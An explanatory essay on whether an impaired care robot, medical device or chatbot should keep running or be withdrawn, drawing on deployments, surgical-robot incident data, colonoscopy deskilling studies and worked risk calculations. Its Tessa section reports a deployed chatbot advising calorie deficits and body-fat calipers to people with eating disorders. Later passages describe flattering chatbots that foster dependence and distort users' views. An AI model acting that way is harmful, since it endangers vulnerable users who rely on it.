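# When an Artificial Caregiver Is Impaired: Whether It Should Keep Working, and Who Should Decide

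## What is an impaired artificial caregiver?

An artificial caregiver is a robot, automated device or conversational system that provides part of a dependent person's care with some autonomy. A dependent person is someone who relies on that caregiver for something they cannot safely do alone, such as getting out of bed, taking the right medicine at the right time or getting help after a fall. The caregiver is impaired when it performs worse than its care task requires, whether or not anyone has noticed.

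People usually stop using a faulty machine until somebody repairs it, but with an artificial caregiver, stopping can also be harmful. A lifting robot with a bad sensor may drop the person it is lifting, and switching it off leaves that person in bed, perhaps all night. Roboticists, device regulators and care providers have each worked on parts of this problem, but few people have written about it as a whole.

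### Kinds of caregiver

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers three types in particular: mobile servants, which fetch and carry things; physical assistants, which support the user's movements; and person carriers. People also depend on pumps, sensors and chatbots, which fit none of these types, so grouping caregivers by the need they meet is more useful.

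Lifting and mobility robots get a person out of bed, onto a toilet or across a room. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* describes a September 2026 showcase in Seoul where developers demonstrated a sliding transfer system for cramped homes and a mobility robot that crosses 100-millimetre steps while steadying its user on the way to the bathroom. When these machines fail, the injury is physical and usually obvious.

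Reminder and monitoring systems prompt a person to eat, drink or take a tablet, and raise an alarm at signs of trouble. Their failures are harder to notice, because a missed prompt leaves no trace except an untaken tablet. Automated medical devices adjust a treatment without waiting for a nurse. For example, an insulin pump can read a glucose sensor and change the dose, and a bed at the Seoul showcase shifts its occupant's posture to prevent pressure sores.

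Conversational systems range from tabletop companions to chatbots that people ask about their symptoms. The Chinese state-run Global Times reports that a small walking robot in a Shenzhen nursing home responds to a resident's stories by briefly summarizing her feelings. Such company counts as care if the person depends on it, as a widow who sees nobody else may have come to do, but it is entertainment for someone with daily visitors.

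### What is in use in 2026

Barcelona has placed 600 small robots in private homes and care centres, according to Reuters' *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly*. Barcelona City Council's *Pilot project with 600 social robots to improve care at home* (2025) describes a plan to put 400 in private homes and 200 in homes for the elderly, for people in the early stages of cognitive decline, without replacing any services they already received. The robot is a screen on a wheeled base, 1.35 metres tall. It reminds its user about medicines and appointments but does not lift anyone. The user can also call a social worker through the robot, and the social worker can then switch on its camera remotely.

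Accounts differ on whether the robot detects falls. Early in 2026, a city councillor told Reuters that the city wanted the robots to detect falls "in the future". In August, Ara's *When they told me if I wanted to live with a robot* (2026) described the robot as already able to raise the alarm after a fall. The councillor is closer to the programme, but the function may have been added between the two reports. One user told Reuters that people behind the device were checking whether she had fallen. If she means that they would know without her calling, she may be relying on a function the robot does not have.

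*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs in Brian and Brenda Marquis's apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. The robot plays him exercise videos, prompts him to eat and take his medicine, and reminds him to wash once he has entered the bathroom. It is a wheeled Stretch 4 from Hello Robot, a model that sells for nearly $30,000. The usual version has a gripper that can hold out a water bottle, but it is far from being able to lift a person. O'Brien calls the helpful, lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream".

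Even so, the couple already depend on this robot. Brenda uses a wheelchair and could not recruit enough home care. She used to fear leaving her husband alone for long, but now she goes out for groceries while the robot stays with him. Its reliability therefore matters more than one would expect from its list of functions, because it may fail while she is out.

By contrast, The Straits Times' *You don't feel so alone* describes a Beijing eldercare centre, opened in March 2026, where officials have deployed 43 robots, several of them for cooking, massage and games. They have since pulled about ten for modification after users made complaints and suggestions. Withdrawal, which means taking a system out of a person's care temporarily or for good, caused little hardship there because visitors can do without a pancake or a back massage for a week.

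Unattended lifting is still in the laboratory. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first transfer from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot without human intervention. The robot moved a 15-kilogram mannequin. The team trained its control policy in simulation and replayed the resulting movements on the real robot without correcting them as it moved. The same movements sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They calculate that each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50-kilogram person, but the present motors are rated for 220. Japanese robots moved real people between 2006 and 2015, but with a caregiver lifting the legs and making fine adjustments.

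### Impairment depends on the task

A robot can be fit for one task and unfit for another at the same time. In *CRAB-H*, a draft method for certifying healthcare robots, Eide and Holt (2026) compare delivering a meal, where failure is an inconvenience, with moving the same patient from bed to wheelchair, where failure can cause injury. They therefore propose listing the abilities critical to each task and the level each ability must reach. C<sub>i</sub> is the level the robot has shown on ability i, and R<sub>i</sub> is the level the task requires. The robot qualifies only if C<sub>i</sub> ≥ R<sub>i</sub> for every critical ability, so excellent navigation cannot make up for poor fall detection.

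Their profile for wheelchair transfer suggests what "required" could mean. The robot must respond within 200 milliseconds when forces stray more than 15% from the plan, and must begin to support a patient within 150 milliseconds of an imbalance greater than 8 degrees. These figures are proposals that have not been tested in robot trials, but the approach is sound, and it explains how one fault can disable lifting and leave conversation unaffected. The same fault can also matter more in one task than in another. The Barcelona user whom Ara interviewed loses patience when her robot doesn't respond to her taps on the screen. That is a nuisance during a memory game, but during an emergency call it would impair the function she most needs.

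By this definition, a robot that never met the requirements for lifting is unsuitable for lifting rather than impaired, and calling it impaired would hide the mistake of choosing it. A record without failures is also only weak evidence that a robot is unimpaired. Eide and Holt ask for at least 20 complete transfers as a pilot test of force control, but they note that no failures in 20 trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 14%, or one transfer in seven.

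### How performance falls

Some impairments are sudden and obvious, such as a burned-out motor or a dead battery. Others are intermittent, so the robot may pass a check in the morning and then fail on the next lift. Intermittent faults are hard for technicians to trace because they are often absent during an inspection.

A silent failure produces no alarm and no visible loss of function. For instance, the robot in New Hampshire gives its washing prompts only after Brian Marquis enters the bathroom. If the sensor there stopped registering him, the robot would continue its other routines but never give those prompts. A sudden or intermittent fault can also be silent, because the term describes how a fault appears to people.

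Drift is a gradual change, in the system or in the people and surroundings it serves, that makes earlier test results unreliable. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on how to identify and manage drift. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, covers methods for detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs. A legal summary on Mondaq lists data inputs as a factor that can lead to drift, along with two factors outside the device, patient demographics and changes in clinical practice.

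In a home, the outside change may be a new rug, a lower bed or a resident who has lost the strength to push up with her legs. The robot is exactly as it was on the day it passed its tests, and the tests no longer describe the job. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a companion proposal on supervising robots after they enter service, put this in mathematical form. Let B be the region of behaviour and surroundings that certification covered, and S(t) the state of things at time t. The deviation is

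Δ(t) = inf<sub>b∈B</sub> ‖S(t) − b‖,

the distance from the present state to the nearest certified one. It is zero while the robot and its surroundings stay inside B. The authors concede that nobody can compute it as a single number, and that in practice it stands for a set of indirect measurements. Its use is conceptual: the distance can grow because the robot has changed or because the world has.

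They want different responses to the two. A change in the robot should reduce what it is allowed to do. Gradual change in its surroundings should lead to fresh certification or a revised statement of where the robot may work, because the old certificate is no longer a valid reference. A sudden departure from approved conditions, such as someone moving the robot into an area it isn't cleared for, calls for an immediate safe response. This distinction helps in deciding what needs fixing, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do right away. Certification takes time, and a resident who has become too weak for the robot's usual lift is in danger whether the fault lies in the robot or in an outdated test.

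### Why switching off may not be safe

A factory machine usually becomes harmless when someone cuts its power. It coasts or brakes to a standstill, and the main loss is production. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive assumption and explains why it doesn't hold for a walking humanoid, which falls over when it loses power. The safe state for such a robot is a balanced stand, which depends on its control software continuing to work. If that software is faulty, there may be no safe way to stop the robot.

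Wheeled care robots mostly avoid that problem, but a similar one arises when a robot is holding a person. The machine that Miller and colleagues used halts automatically when its point of balance moves outside the area under its base. Halting only ends the trial when the robot is holding a mannequin, but it could leave a patient suspended in the robot's arms. Eide and Holt therefore separate withdrawing a robot's permission to work from physically stopping it. The robot can lose permission for further tasks at once but still return the patient to a supported position before it stops. The machinery standard they cite, IEC 60204-1, allows three kinds of stop: immediate removal of power, a controlled stop followed by removal of power, and a controlled stop with the power left on.

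The second difficulty is that the person still needs help after the machine stops. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes a test robot at the University of York that pauses when it can find no safe path around a person. That is sensible when the robot is carrying pasta ingredients to the kitchen, but a pause of the same length could be dangerous if the person were sitting on the edge of a bed waiting for support.

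In care, a safe state has to take in both the system and the person. It is a condition in which neither action nor inaction poses an unacceptable immediate risk. A robot switched off in the hall may satisfy a machinery inspector while the woman in the bedroom cannot reach the toilet. Because the definition covers only immediate risk, a state that is safe now may not stay safe. Lying in bed is safe at one in the morning but much less so by the following afternoon, after missed medicines and many hours in one position. Reaching a safe state also does not show that the rest of the task is feasible, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and control.

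Three further terms describe what can happen short of a full stop, or after one:

- Restricted mode is planned operation with fewer functions, lower speed or closer supervision, once someone has found or suspects an impairment. A robot might go on giving reminders and stop lifting.
- A fallback is the person, device or procedure that meets the need when the system cannot. Barcelona City Council's *Municipal Telecare Service* offers human cover at all hours and recommends that people living alone leave a copy of their keys, so that a responder can get in.
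- Handover is the transfer of a care task from the system to a human who is able and ready to take it. A message on a sleeping carer's telephone is only a request for one.

### The resident: an invented example

In this invented case, a woman with moderate dementia lives alone. A robot helps her from bed to wheelchair, reminds her to take her medicines and calls for help if she falls. One night its depth camera, which measures how far away things are, starts to give wrong distances now and then. The nearest human carer is 40 minutes away.

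No deployment described above offers that combination. The reminders and emergency calls are ordinary in 2026, but the unattended lifting is ahead of anything in use. The fault itself is realistic. One common type of depth camera, like the one on the hand of the Hello Robot in BTA's *Home Care Robots*, a set of press photographs, has two lenses a fixed distance apart. It calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images, so the distance is wrong when the software matches the wrong points. The cause can be a change in the robot, such as a knocked lens, or a change in the home, such as a dim room or a plain white sheet with nothing on it to match.

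The fault is intermittent and goes undetected until the robot or a person checks a reading against another source. It impairs the transfer, where an error of a few centimetres can push an arm into the resident's ribs instead of under her back. It may not affect the medicine reminders if they run from a clock, and it could affect the fall alarm only if the alarm uses the same camera.

How dangerous it is to stop depends on where she is when the fault appears. If she is asleep in bed, she is safe for some hours unless she tries to get up alone, as a person with dementia may well do. If she is halfway to the wheelchair, she is not safe, and 40 minutes is far too long to leave her there. Whether finishing the transfer is riskier than waiting depends on how often the camera is wrong and by how much, and nobody in the flat can measure either.

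Other people are involved, all of them elsewhere. The operator is the care home, hospital, agency or household that runs the robot (EU law calls a professional operator a deployer). The manufacturer makes and updates the robot, and the EU's AI Act calls it the provider. The resident has dementia and may be able to decide about a lift on some nights but not on others. When she can't, the decision may fall to a surrogate, a person with authority to decide for someone who lacks the capacity to do so. The surrogate is probably asleep at that hour.

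## What harm comes from keeping it running, and what harm from withdrawing it?

The resident's case is invented. The documented cases involve a chatbot for people with eating disorders, robots in operating theatres, AI tools in endoscopy clinics and companion apps. Most of these records cover one of the two harms much better than the other. A faulty system that keeps running tends to cause events that someone can record, for example in a screenshot or an incident report. When people go without care after a withdrawal, there is often no event to report, and it may be nobody's job to look for them.

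### The Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. A handful of paid staff ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. Contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. By 2023 the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply.

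On 31 March 2023, NEDA told the helpline staff that it would lay them off in June, citing long waits and growing legal liability. The staff had told NEDA four days earlier that they had voted to unionize, and NEDA denies that the vote influenced its decision. Vice's *eating disorder helpline fires staff transitions to chatbot after unionization* quotes a staff member, Abbie Harper, who wrote that a chatbot was replacing them. NEDA also asked volunteers to stop giving one-to-one support and test the chatbot instead.

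The chatbot, Tessa, had been running since February 2022. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that designed it, with NEDA's funding, as a body image course lasting several weeks. It could only give prewritten replies. In a small study, college students who used it worried less about their weight and shape three and six months later than a control group did. In one of the failures the team also published, Tessa asked a user to name a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply congratulated them. Even when it worked as designed, a program that could not recognise a plan not to eat was unsuitable for a helpline's work.

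In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could generate answers that nobody had written in advance. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, said the contract covered the upgrade. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

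NEDA had been warned in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders association, sent it screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. The wording disappeared soon after she reported it. Rauws says it came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also describes a bad answer that the generative feature gave early in 2023, but Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means.

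In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. It also recommended skin calipers for measuring body fat and suggested where to buy them, according to her account in CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. As she pointed out, most people would find the calorie advice harmless, but focusing on weight loss makes an eating disorder worse.

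*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA officials first called Maxwell's claims a lie in a post. Maxwell says they deleted the post after she sent them the screenshots. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, then reproduced the fault. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots.

A week later, NEDA denied that it had meant the chatbot as a replacement. In a statement on 7 June, Thompson said that the helpline and Tessa were two separate decisions that people might have conflated, and that NEDA had never meant people to think the chatbot offered the "same type of human connection" as the helpline. But in a recording of the 31 March call that NPR obtained, the board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. An email to volunteers that day also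 linked the helpline's closure to Tessa. NEDA may well have believed that Tessa was no match for a person and still planned to send people to it, and the distinction would have made little difference to someone looking for the helpline in June.

Taking Tessa down was the right decision. Its advice was dangerous to the people it served, and a second person had reproduced it. NEDA did not know what else the system might produce, so it could not simply warn users off certain topics. Removing the generative feature and keeping the script might have preserved part of the service, but Cass itself blamed the script for the October complaint. Tessa was a course on body image, and most users could probably interrupt it for a few weeks without much harm.

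The larger gap arose because NEDA had already dismantled the alternative, its helpline. Reports disagree on whether the helpline closed in May or on 1 June, but by early June neither service was available. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, and one of its executives had directed people in crisis to 988, the national crisis line. These were poor substitutes for some of what the volunteers did. One volunteer recalled an 11-year-old in Greece who was afraid her parents would punish her for being ill. The volunteers reassured her that the illness was not her fault.

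None of these reports gives the number of people who followed Tessa's advice, or who looked for the helpline and found it gone. The bad answers that became public were reported by people who worked in the field and could recognise them. The case shows that both harms were possible at once for the same group of people, but we can't tell from it which was larger.

### Robots that fail during surgery

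For physical systems, the longest record comes from surgery. US manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain incidents to the FDA, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report covers an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. A reported death therefore does not prove that the device caused it.

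Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons carried out an estimated 1.75 million robotic procedures. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review of complications and lawsuits, gives their totals: 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, deaths and injuries together averaged about 83 per 100,000 procedures. The most common specific failure was a piece of a burnt or broken instrument falling into the patient, followed by electrical arcing and instruments activating by accident.

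The surgical team interrupted the procedure in 10.4% of the reported events. It restarted the system in 3.1% of events, changed to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. The last three figures add up to more than 10.4%, presumably because some teams tried a restart before switching technique or rescheduling. In the great majority of events, the operation apparently continued without such an interruption.

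Newer data cover other machines, but hardware still fails during operations. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in FDA reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery. Like the older study, this one can't show how often such failures happen, because the database records incidents, not operations that went well.

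Hospitals that follow all their own patients can calculate a rate. In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, surgeons at two sites recorded malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations, mostly in the console, monitor or camera. One patient had a severe bladder injury, which the investigators judged the robot had probably caused, and the surgeons finished the operation by open surgery. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1* describes 50 patients at a UK centre. The robot malfunctioned in one of the 48 cases where this was recorded, and the surgeons abandoned it or reverted to the conventional technique in two of 39. With so few cases, the true rate of abandonment could be from about 1% to 17%.

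These malfunction rates are several times higher than the rate implied by the old FDA reports, which is about one reported malfunction per 200 procedures. The robots and definitions differ, but the gap probably also arises partly because staff don't file a report each time a monitor briefly goes blank. A similar register for care robots would probably undercount their failures.

None of these figures comes from a care robot, and the analogy between surgical and care robots is weakest when the machine stops. A surgeon controls the surgical robot from inside the operating room, where the patient is anaesthetised and the team can usually finish the operation another way. Stopping the robot prolongs the operation and sometimes means a larger incision, but the care continues. In the resident's flat, the person who could take over is 40 minutes away. The surgical record shows that people can withdraw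 a failing machine during a dangerous task with tolerable results, provided that someone who can take over is already there.

### How reliance weakens the fallback

When a machine works well, the people around it have reasons to stop preparing for its absence. NEDA stopped openly and in a single decision. More often it would happen gradually, as when a care home with a reliable lifting robot decides not to replace a night carer who leaves. The staffing then looks adequate until the robot fails. The volunteers NEDA asked to test Tessa were still around in a sense, but they were no longer talking to callers.

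Staff may lose skills even when they stay in their jobs. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

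At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

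Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in 17 whose adenoma would have been found before and now might be missed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. These matter most for cancer, but they were too rare in the study to draw much of a conclusion.

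The study was observational and used existing records, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found an association, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

Critics proposed other explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors find less. The actual increase was larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months,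 and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker pointed to major changes in the endoscopy departments during the study.

Osmani's distinction between lost skill and changed habits makes little difference to the patient being treated that day, but it would affect how quickly a doctor could recover. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before, during and after their use of the software. They measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

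| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and neither group was significantly worse after its removal than before its introduction. The researchers, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may fade once the software is gone. However, the Norwegian study can't rule out a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval extending down to 0.76. Some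 of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Some evidence points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with such software later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, though they studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal.

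If the Polish result holds up, care staff would perform worst just after a machine is suddenly withdrawn, because they have been relying on it and have had no time to readjust. Regular practice without the machine may not be enough to prevent this, since the Polish endoscopists were already working without the software on a large share of their days. But finding polyps is a visual skill, and none of these studies involved lifting patients. A carer who has not done a manual transfer for a year may forget how to do it safely, or may remember how but no longer be fit enough.

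The claim that families visit less once a machine is in the house has weaker support. None of the studies here tracks whether relatives visit less often. The nearest evidence is about users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates long exposure to flattering chatbots with people turning to them for advice instead of to people close to them. Brenda Marquis, who now goes out for groceries while the robot stays with her husband, illustrates both the benefit and the risk. She needs those trips, and they are part of what the robot is for. But if she also stopped asking anyone to look in on him, the robot would be his only cover while she was out.

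### When a companion changes or closes

Users can suffer when they lose a companion chatbot, even though it does no lifting and gives out no medicine. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay. The app kept working, but users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down altogether a few months later, and some of its users held digital funerals. A researcher named Banks studied Soulmate users' reactions and found that they wavered between treating the closure as the end of a product, the end of a relationship and a death.

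Both episodes appear in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which examines how people react when a companion changes or disappears. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab, collected 307,717 readable posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 posts and found that 50 discussed an ending of some kind. The team then used a language model to search the whole collection and pick out 86,551 posts. They closely read about 800 posts from this set and from further Reddit searches, working in six rounds and stopping when new posts no longer added anything to their categories.

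The figure of 86,551 is not a count of people in mourning, because the language model also selected posts that were not about endings. When the researchers tested it on their sample of 500, it selected 68 posts, and by their own reading 27 of those were not about endings. This did little damage to the study, because they discarded irrelevant posts by hand.

They found that many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software, and might believe that "she" was intact but trapped behind a new safety filter. Users who named the companion and spoke of it as a partner tended to describe grief, while those who treated it as a tool complained about poor service. Those who believed they could reverse the change kept trying to, such as by loading old conversations into a different chatbot. One wrote of being "addicted" to a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who saw the loss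 as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

Users who ended the relationship themselves, even if the decision hurt, showed more closure than users whose companion had been altered or removed by a company. One man uninstalled an app because he was spending too much time in its imaginary world and too little with his wife and children. He felt empty afterwards, but he knew what had happened and why. The researchers conclude that platforms should provide clear endings and let users choose them where possible.

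That is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is limited. People who post about a lost companion are probably more upset than those who don't, and nobody interviewed them or measured their health. Users who decide to leave may have been readier to do so, in which case their choice would be as much a sign of recovery as a cause of it. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to choose an ending or remember an explanation of it, and her surrogate or care home would decide for her.

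Safety measures can cause the same distress. Character.AI, a large companion platform, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old who had used one of its chatbots intensively died by suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". An operator that repairs a dangerous fault in a companion may also change the voice or manner its user was attached to, and the user may feel a loss even though the service never stopped.

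### Comparing the two harms

Whether a withdrawal leaves someone worse off depends partly on what it is compared with. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one, but not if it merely fails to benefit them. They list "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company discontinues the product, among the traits that could cause harm, though they describe their causal claims as untested hypotheses.

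When a caregiver is withdrawn, the first comparison distinguishes two losses that look the same at the time. Suppose two people lose the same chatbot. One still has the friends and the helpline she had before, so she is back where she started. The other has lost touch with her friends, and her helpline closed because the chatbot was there to replace it, so she is worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. But this comparison gives too little weight to need. If a man had no help before a robot arrived and has none after it leaves, he is no worse off than if it had never come, even though he can't get out of bed.

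Many people are in a position more like his. Vecchione and colleagues spent six months studying 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They interviewed all 18 at the start, and smaller groups also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups and gave final interviews. For most of them, the chatbot filled existing gaps in support rather than replacing other help. They had these gaps because therapy cost too much, the waiting list was too long or they did not want to burden their friends. One said she wished she had somebody to talk to, but her main outlet was "a bot".

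The same participants described harm from continued use. Some had become dependent on the chatbot, and some found that its constant agreement distorted their view of events. They knew about these risks but kept using it because they saw few alternatives.

This comes closer than any of the other studies to recording both harms in the same people, but it measures neither. Tessa's critics documented the bad advice but didn't follow the people who lost the helpline. The surgical reports count malfunctions. The Polish and Norwegian studies measure what doctors can do without the software, but not what happened to the patients whose growths they missed. Vecchione and colleagues heard about both sides from people who were free to keep their chatbots, so their interviews can't show how those people would have fared if someone had taken the chatbots away.

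## When is continuing less risky than stopping?

Without a study that directly compares the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing, whoever decides about a particular machine must estimate both. Risk analysts usually calculate expected harm by multiplying the chance of each bad outcome by its severity and adding up the results for each option. They then compare the totals. This method leaves out some duties, such as keeping a promise to the person receiving care, but it puts stopping and continuing on the same scale.

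For an artificial caregiver, the expected harm of option i over one night is

H<sub>i</sub> = p × q<sub>i</sub> × s<sub>i</sub>,

where p is the chance that the person needs help, q<sub>i</sub> is the chance of an injury when she does, and s<sub>i</sub> is how severe that injury is on average. Stopping has a q of its own.

### Three options for the resident

All the numbers in this example are invented. The resident needs to get up on half of all nights, usually to reach the toilet. When the robot with the faulty camera lifts her, it injures her 5% of the time. If it is switched off, she tries to get up alone and injures herself in 8% of attempts. In restricted mode, the robot doesn't lift her, but it talks to her, asks her to stay in bed and calls the carer, who is 40 minutes away. She then tries to get up alone only a quarter of the time. For now, suppose all injuries are equally severe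 and the carer never injures her.

| Option | What happens when she needs to rise | Chance of injury per night |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation | The robot lifts her | 0.5 × 5% = 2.5% |
| Complete stop | She tries alone | 0.5 × 8% = 4% |
| Restricted mode | She waits for the carer three times in four and otherwise tries alone | 0.5 × 0.25 × 8% = 1% |

Switching off the faulty robot is the most dangerous of the three options. Continuing to lift her is safer than switching it off if fewer than 8% of lifts injure her, but safer than restricted mode only if fewer than 2% do. Between those rates, the right choice depends on whether the robot has a restricted mode, which the manufacturer decided long before the night in question.

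The estimate that she would try alone a quarter of the time is the least certain number here, because a woman with moderate dementia may forget within a minute that somebody is coming. If she tried alone more than 62.5% of the time, restricted mode would be more dangerous than letting the robot lift her. Even at a quarter, the chance of at least one injury over 30 nights is 26% in restricted mode, compared with 53% in full operation and 71% after a complete stop. Restricted mode is therefore only a stopgap until someone repairs the robot or arranges a night carer.

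These figures apply while she is still in bed. If the camera fails when the robot is already holding her, the choice is between lowering her and finishing the lift, and each would need its own estimate.

### Severity and the cost of waiting

A woman who slides to the floor while getting out of bed alone may only bruise herself, but a robot could drop her from a greater height. If injuries caused by the robot were on average 1.6 times as severe as those from getting up alone, full operation and a complete stop would be equally bad, and restricted mode would still be better than either.

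The table does not include the harm of waiting. In restricted mode, she needs the toilet and has to wait up to 40 minutes for the carer on 37.5% of nights. Let w be the harm of one such wait as a fraction of the harm of one injury. The expected harm per night is then 0.01 + 0.375w in restricted mode and 0.025 in full operation. The two are equal when w is 0.04, meaning that one wait is one twenty-fifth as harmful as an injury.

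So the answer changes for anyone who thinks that 25 of these waits are worse than one injury. Few people would think so if the typical injury is a broken hip, but many would if it is a bruise and the typical wait ends in wet sheets and tears. Those people should prefer the robot to keep lifting. Even a w of one hundredth of an injury raises the rate below which lifting is better than restricted mode from 2% to 2.75%.

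### When the 5% is a guess

Nobody in the flat knows that the robot injures her in 5% of lifts. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the rate and decides to find out by testing, counting any failed lift as an injury. One way to express having no idea is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the tests begin. After n lifts without a failure, the expected failure rate is

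1 / (n + 2),

a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 48 faultless lifts it is exactly 2%, so the 49th brings it below the level at which lifting beats restricted mode. If one of the lifts fails, the formula becomes 2 / (n + 2) and the engineer needs 99.

An expected rate below 2% leaves a fair chance that the true rate is higher. A robot that fails in 5% of lifts would still get through 49 of them without a failure about 8% of the time. A more cautious engineer would ask for a 95% upper confidence bound of 2%. This means enough faultless lifts that a robot with a failure rate of 2% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of managing them all:

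0.98<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 149. A robot that fails in 5% of lifts would pass that test about once in 2,000 attempts. By either standard, the 20 transfers that Eide and Holt propose as a pilot test are far too few.

The engineer can't test the robot on the resident. At the rate she gets up, 149 lifts would take about ten months, and if the true injury rate were 5%, the robot would injure her about seven times. The engineer would have to use a weighted dummy, which doesn't panic or grab the robot's arm. The tests would measure how often the robot fails with a passive load, and it could fail more often with her.

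### Old tests and new ones

Suppose the robot completed 1,000 lifts without a failure before its camera developed a fault. Those lifts are evidence about a robot with a working camera. Adding them in full to the new tests would put the expected failure rate near 0.1% straight away, but it would assume that the fault makes no difference to lifting, and the engineer is still trying to find out whether it does.

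A better approach is to give the old record only as much weight as the chance that it still applies. Suppose either the camera misread a plain white sheet once and the failure rate is still 0.1%, or somebody has knocked the lens and the rate is now 10%. If the two are equally likely, the expected rate is about 5%, the same as in the table. It then takes 14 faultless lifts to bring the expected rate below 2%, compared with 49 from the uniform prior. The number of tests an engineer needs therefore depends a good deal on what she believed beforehand, and she should state that belief.

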